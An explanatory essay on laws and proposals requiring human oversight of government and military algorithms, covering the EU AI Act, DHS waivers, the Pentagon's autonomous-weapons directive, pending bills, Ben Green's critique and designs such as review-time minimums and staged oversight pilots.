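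### What the civilian rules demand

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border agencies. This is the closest the Act comes to a staffing rule. EU lawmakers have postponed the oversight duties for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet measure the effect of those duties. The Act exempts military systems.

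British law on fully automated decisions has become less strict. Organisations used to need a specific legal ground, such as the person's consent, to let software alone make a decision with serious effects. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, they generally may do so if they tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. A right to ask for human review can help someone wrongly refused a loan, but it comes too late for someone already injured by a wrong decision. It also relies on the person to notice the error, as Robodebt did.

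The main American rule for civilian agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on things like health, safety or civil rights. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, train the operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

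The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which handles border control, immigration enforcement and disaster relief, added a broader waiver to its own rules in September 2026. Its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including the bans on particular uses, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. One ban stops staff from relying solely on AI output to arrest or search someone, impose a civil penalty or refuse a benefit. The officer must consult other officials and record the reasons for a waiver. The officer cannot use this power to waive a law or a governmentwide policy such as M-25-21, but can grant the separate waiver that M-25-21 provides.

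An emergency might justify a waiver, for instance if checking every case would delay help after a hurricane. The weakness is that the official who decides whether to grant a waiver is also responsible for promoting AI in the department.

DHS also changed which systems need human oversight. Its previous directive covered AI that affected safety or rights and AI used for significant or final decisions. The new one covers only high-impact uses. A manager could argue that a risk score doesn't qualify because it is one consideration among several and not a principal basis for the decision. Such a score can still change the result, as Kentucky's bail recommendations did even though judges often went against them.

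### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that operators need not be in constant control. Those who authorise or operate a weapon must follow the laws of war, safety rules and military doctrine. The quoted phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the setting.

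A flexible standard for review time is reasonable, because a missile-defence crew may have only a minute to act, while planners can spend days assessing a building as a target. No single minimum would be useful for both. But a standard this flexible is hard to enforce, since almost any brief approval could count as "appropriate".

The directive is also unclear about how precisely a person must choose a target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby. If they hit an unlawful target, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible.

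Some weapons involve a person only because the military chooses to use them that way. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. A commander could change that procedure much faster than engineers could redesign the drone.

A larger gap is that the directive covers weapons, while much military AI is used earlier, to find and rank targets. At Minab, people approved the target and the missiles hit it. The strike could therefore have formally met the directive's standard, even though the approval was based on an outdated record.

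On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The April revision of its targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg obtained, may indicate where policy is heading. It envisages moving from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Instead of approving each action, the person would have to notice a mistake in time to stop it. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on relying on AI but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

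The Pentagon has also struggled to apply its own guidance. In 2021 it set out six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under development. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, so officials who ignored them may not have broken a rule.

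The GAO's findings on staffing are firmer. The division that helps military offices apply the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April. A council meant to share good practice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The people responsible for preventing thin oversight therefore lack time and staff.

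### Bills that would require more

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI* reports that the bill would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans. The authorisation requirement is clear, but a person could meet it by approving a strike after a one-second glance.

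A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sets out in more detail how people would check a system. It would require records of how a system selected its targets, a new review whenever its AI changed significantly, and confidential channels for staff to report misuse, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The targeting records would let investigators see why a target was on a list, which is still unclear in the case of Minab.

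The most detailed proposal with Republican support is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specify some of what it requires. Operators would have to have enough data to monitor a system, and be able to supervise it, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of target selection, and log failures and near misses in a central database. This database could do some of what crash reports do for car safety if people outside the unit responsible could see it.

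The draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The Pentagon would also have to assess whether AI is eroding essential military skills, a problem like the one Bainbridge identified in industrial plants. The committee otherwise supports rapid adoption and wants the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

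None of this is law yet. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, while a vote to begin debate on the Senate's bill failed on 14 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its directive but gave the Pentagon more discretion over the content. Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the text could appear within days. No one yet knows how many of the Senate's oversight provisions will survive. Both versions expire if Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, and the AI Guardrails Act expires then too unless it becomes law first.

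State bills that call for human review have a similar weakness. One objection to Georgia's Senate Bill 444 was that a reviewer could approve the machine's answer in a microsecond. That is exaggerated, but the criticism is fair for any bill that requires human review without setting a standard for its quality.

### Green's argument against human oversight policies

The best-known critique of these rules is by the Michigan researcher Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers on particular risk scores. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasised the official's discretion to disagree, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has four steps:

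1. Governments allow officials to use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
2. That condition protects the public only if the person can tell the algorithm's good decisions from its bad ones.
3. Most research finds that people cannot do this reliably.
4. Officials and courts nevertheless treat the person's presence as a reason to accept algorithms they would otherwise reject or improve.

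He concludes that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt without making them much safer.

A ban on solely automated decisions is the easiest of these rules to get around, because an agency can add someone who approves everything. Real discretion doesn't help if the reviewer uses it badly. Police in London judged three times as many face-recognition matches to be correct as actually were, and many American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and jailed more people as a result. Green adds that documents calling for "meaningful" oversight never define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm, weigh all the evidence and be free to disagree. But in experiments, explanations often failed to help, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

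Green's main example of the fourth step is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in the scores, but allowed judges to consider them in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because there is no reason to use the scores unless they are allowed to change some sentences, and if they are, a judge's discretion doesn't remove the worry about their accuracy.

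Oversight rules can also shift blame to junior staff, much as Elish described. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief, who had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to give the detective such a weak tool.

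The third step is well supported if "reliably" means catching nearly every error, but less reliable checking can still be useful. Skitka's students caught almost half of the aid's mistakes, and the Colorado teams seem to have protected children better with a score than without one. Green also cites a study in which child-protection staff near Pittsburgh overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A mandate can therefore reduce net harm even when reviewers are imperfect.

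The fourth step has less evidence behind it. *Loomis* is one case in which a court used human discretion to justify a tool it had doubts about. Showing that oversight rules generally lead to worse systems would require comparing what agencies adopt with and without such rules, but Green relies on examples. Hegseth's January strategy suggests that some officials would adopt AI quickly whether or not an oversight rule reassured them.

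### Justifying a system before using it

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights. It would then assess how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted, given what is at stake:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
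|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to test the two together. Developers would first run quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then repeat them with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring afterwards, because behaviour can change, as it did among Kentucky's judges. Finally, the agency would publish its case and wait for approval by the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

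This process could have stopped Robodebt, since the government would have had to explain in writing why an annual average was a lawful measure of fortnightly income. It would be harder to apply to Maven, because the Pentagon could not publish much of the evidence. Congressional committees could review it in private, but outsiders would have to trust the committees.

The drawback of Green's proposal is delay. He would have governments keep decisions in human hands unless research supports using an algorithm, which is a safe default only if people do the job reasonably well. Waiting years for proof that stability control worked would have led to more deaths. Green replies that agencies can improve human decisions in other ways in the meantime. His proposal is also untested, because nobody has yet compared agencies that follow his process with agencies that don't.

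### Regulating people and machines together

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share much of this diagnosis but draw a different lesson. The three American law professors disagree among themselves about how much to trust algorithms, and take no joint position on which decisions to automate. They argue that regulators "often deploy humans sloppily", and call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A regulator who falls into it sees something an algorithm does badly, adds a person who is supposed to do it better, and assumes the combination will have the strengths of both.

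Using human reviewers and software together creates problems that neither has alone. For example, a tired radiologist may search a scan less thoroughly because software has marked one part of it. Rules about the radiologist's qualifications and the software's accuracy would not address this.

Crootof and colleagues say regulators should first decide what the person is there to do. The person might correct errors, keep a service running when the machine fails, slow a decision down, protect the dignity of the people affected or take responsibility for the result. These jobs need different conditions. Someone who takes over in an emergency needs regular practice, while someone who corrects errors needs time and independent evidence. A person who is there only to be accountable may not improve safety, and a law that doesn't define the job could end up paying for that person when the public expects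 someone to correct errors.

They would then regulate the technology, the people and the organisation as one system, as safety regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. One example is the lost-train alert that investigators recommended for the Washington Metro. For Minab, the same approach would mean deciding who checks how old a target record is and making sure that person's correction reaches the database.

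Green also wants agencies to test people and algorithms together, so this is less of a reply to him than it may seem. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Green would require agencies to show that a system should be used at all, while Crootof and colleagues concentrate on making it work once someone has decided to use it. A government could reasonably do both for a required system in a safety-critical setting. However, the approach may work less well for police risk scores than for railways, because railway machines have narrower tasks.

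### Stronger designs and the evidence for them

Several more specific requirements could make oversight less thin. Some have evidence behind them, while others are only proposals.

| Requirement | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Proposed; no known trial has compared different minimums |
| Protection for staff who override | Proposed; theory predicts more overrides, both right and wrong |
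| Access to primary evidence | Laboratory tests, in which people often did not look at it |
| Published override and error rates | Proposed; Kenyan clinics tried private scores for staff, but not in a randomised comparison |
| Conditions for stopping a system | Used in practice, but not compared with having none |
| Oversight that loosens in stages | A pilot began in Utah in October 2026 |
| More reviewers for riskier cases | A large randomised trial in Swedish breast screening |

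A minimum review time limits how many cases an organisation can handle. Suppose a unit has 600 cases a day and must spend at least ten minutes on each. That takes 100 hours, or 13 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If the unit has only five reviewers, they can give 240 cases the required time, and managers must hire more people, leave cases waiting or break the rule. This helps reveal a staffing shortage before anyone is hurt. But reviewers can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, and the delay could be deadly in an emergency department. The rule is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as refusing weeks of rehabilitation, than to urgent ones.

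Protecting overrides would help most where managers punish them, as UnitedHealth's managers allegedly did. It could do harm where staff already override too often. Some agencies instead require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override, which Green says researchers should evaluate. That may stop careless overrides, but it also makes accepting a wrong answer easier than overriding it. Asking reviewers for a brief reason both when they accept the output and when they reject it would avoid favoring either choice, but it would add paperwork.

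Access to the original evidence helps only if reviewers look at it, and the students in Skitka's study often seem not to have done so. A stronger rule would require reviewers to examine a particular item, such as a recent satellite image of a proposed target, and require the system to log whether they opened it. The log could not prove that they looked carefully, so managers would still need to plant errors or re-check a sample of cases.

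Publishing override rates without error rates could make oversight worse. According to Green, some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. An agency with an accurate system and careful reviewers might then push staff to disagree more often just to look independent. Also publishing error rates from independent checks would reduce that pressure and let outsiders compare hospitals or police forces.

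A stop condition states in advance what will make an organisation suspend a system. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many, which shows that a hospital can act on simple warning signs. M-25-21 sets a partial stop condition by requiring agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. A stronger condition would set a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of missed sepsis cases, and name someone outside the project who must act if it is exceeded. Staff would also need a safe way to work while the system was off.

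Utah is testing staged oversight in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. The state-approved pilot lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. This plan has doctors check most closely at the start, when least is known about the system, and takes less of their time later.

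However, these samples are too small to rule out rare errors. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 10 per cent chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39 per cent chance among the first 500, even if the physicians notice every mistake. This uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm. A tool that chose doses for patients with sepsis would need thousands of closely checked cases before the same reasoning could justify looser oversight.

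The stages that Becker's describes also depend on how many patients the system has treated. A safer plan would make each step depend on results as well, and would bring back full approval if errors increased. The weekly sample would have to be large enough to reveal the increase. If the error rate rose to 5 per cent, a sample of 20 prescriptions would contain no errors in about one week out of three.
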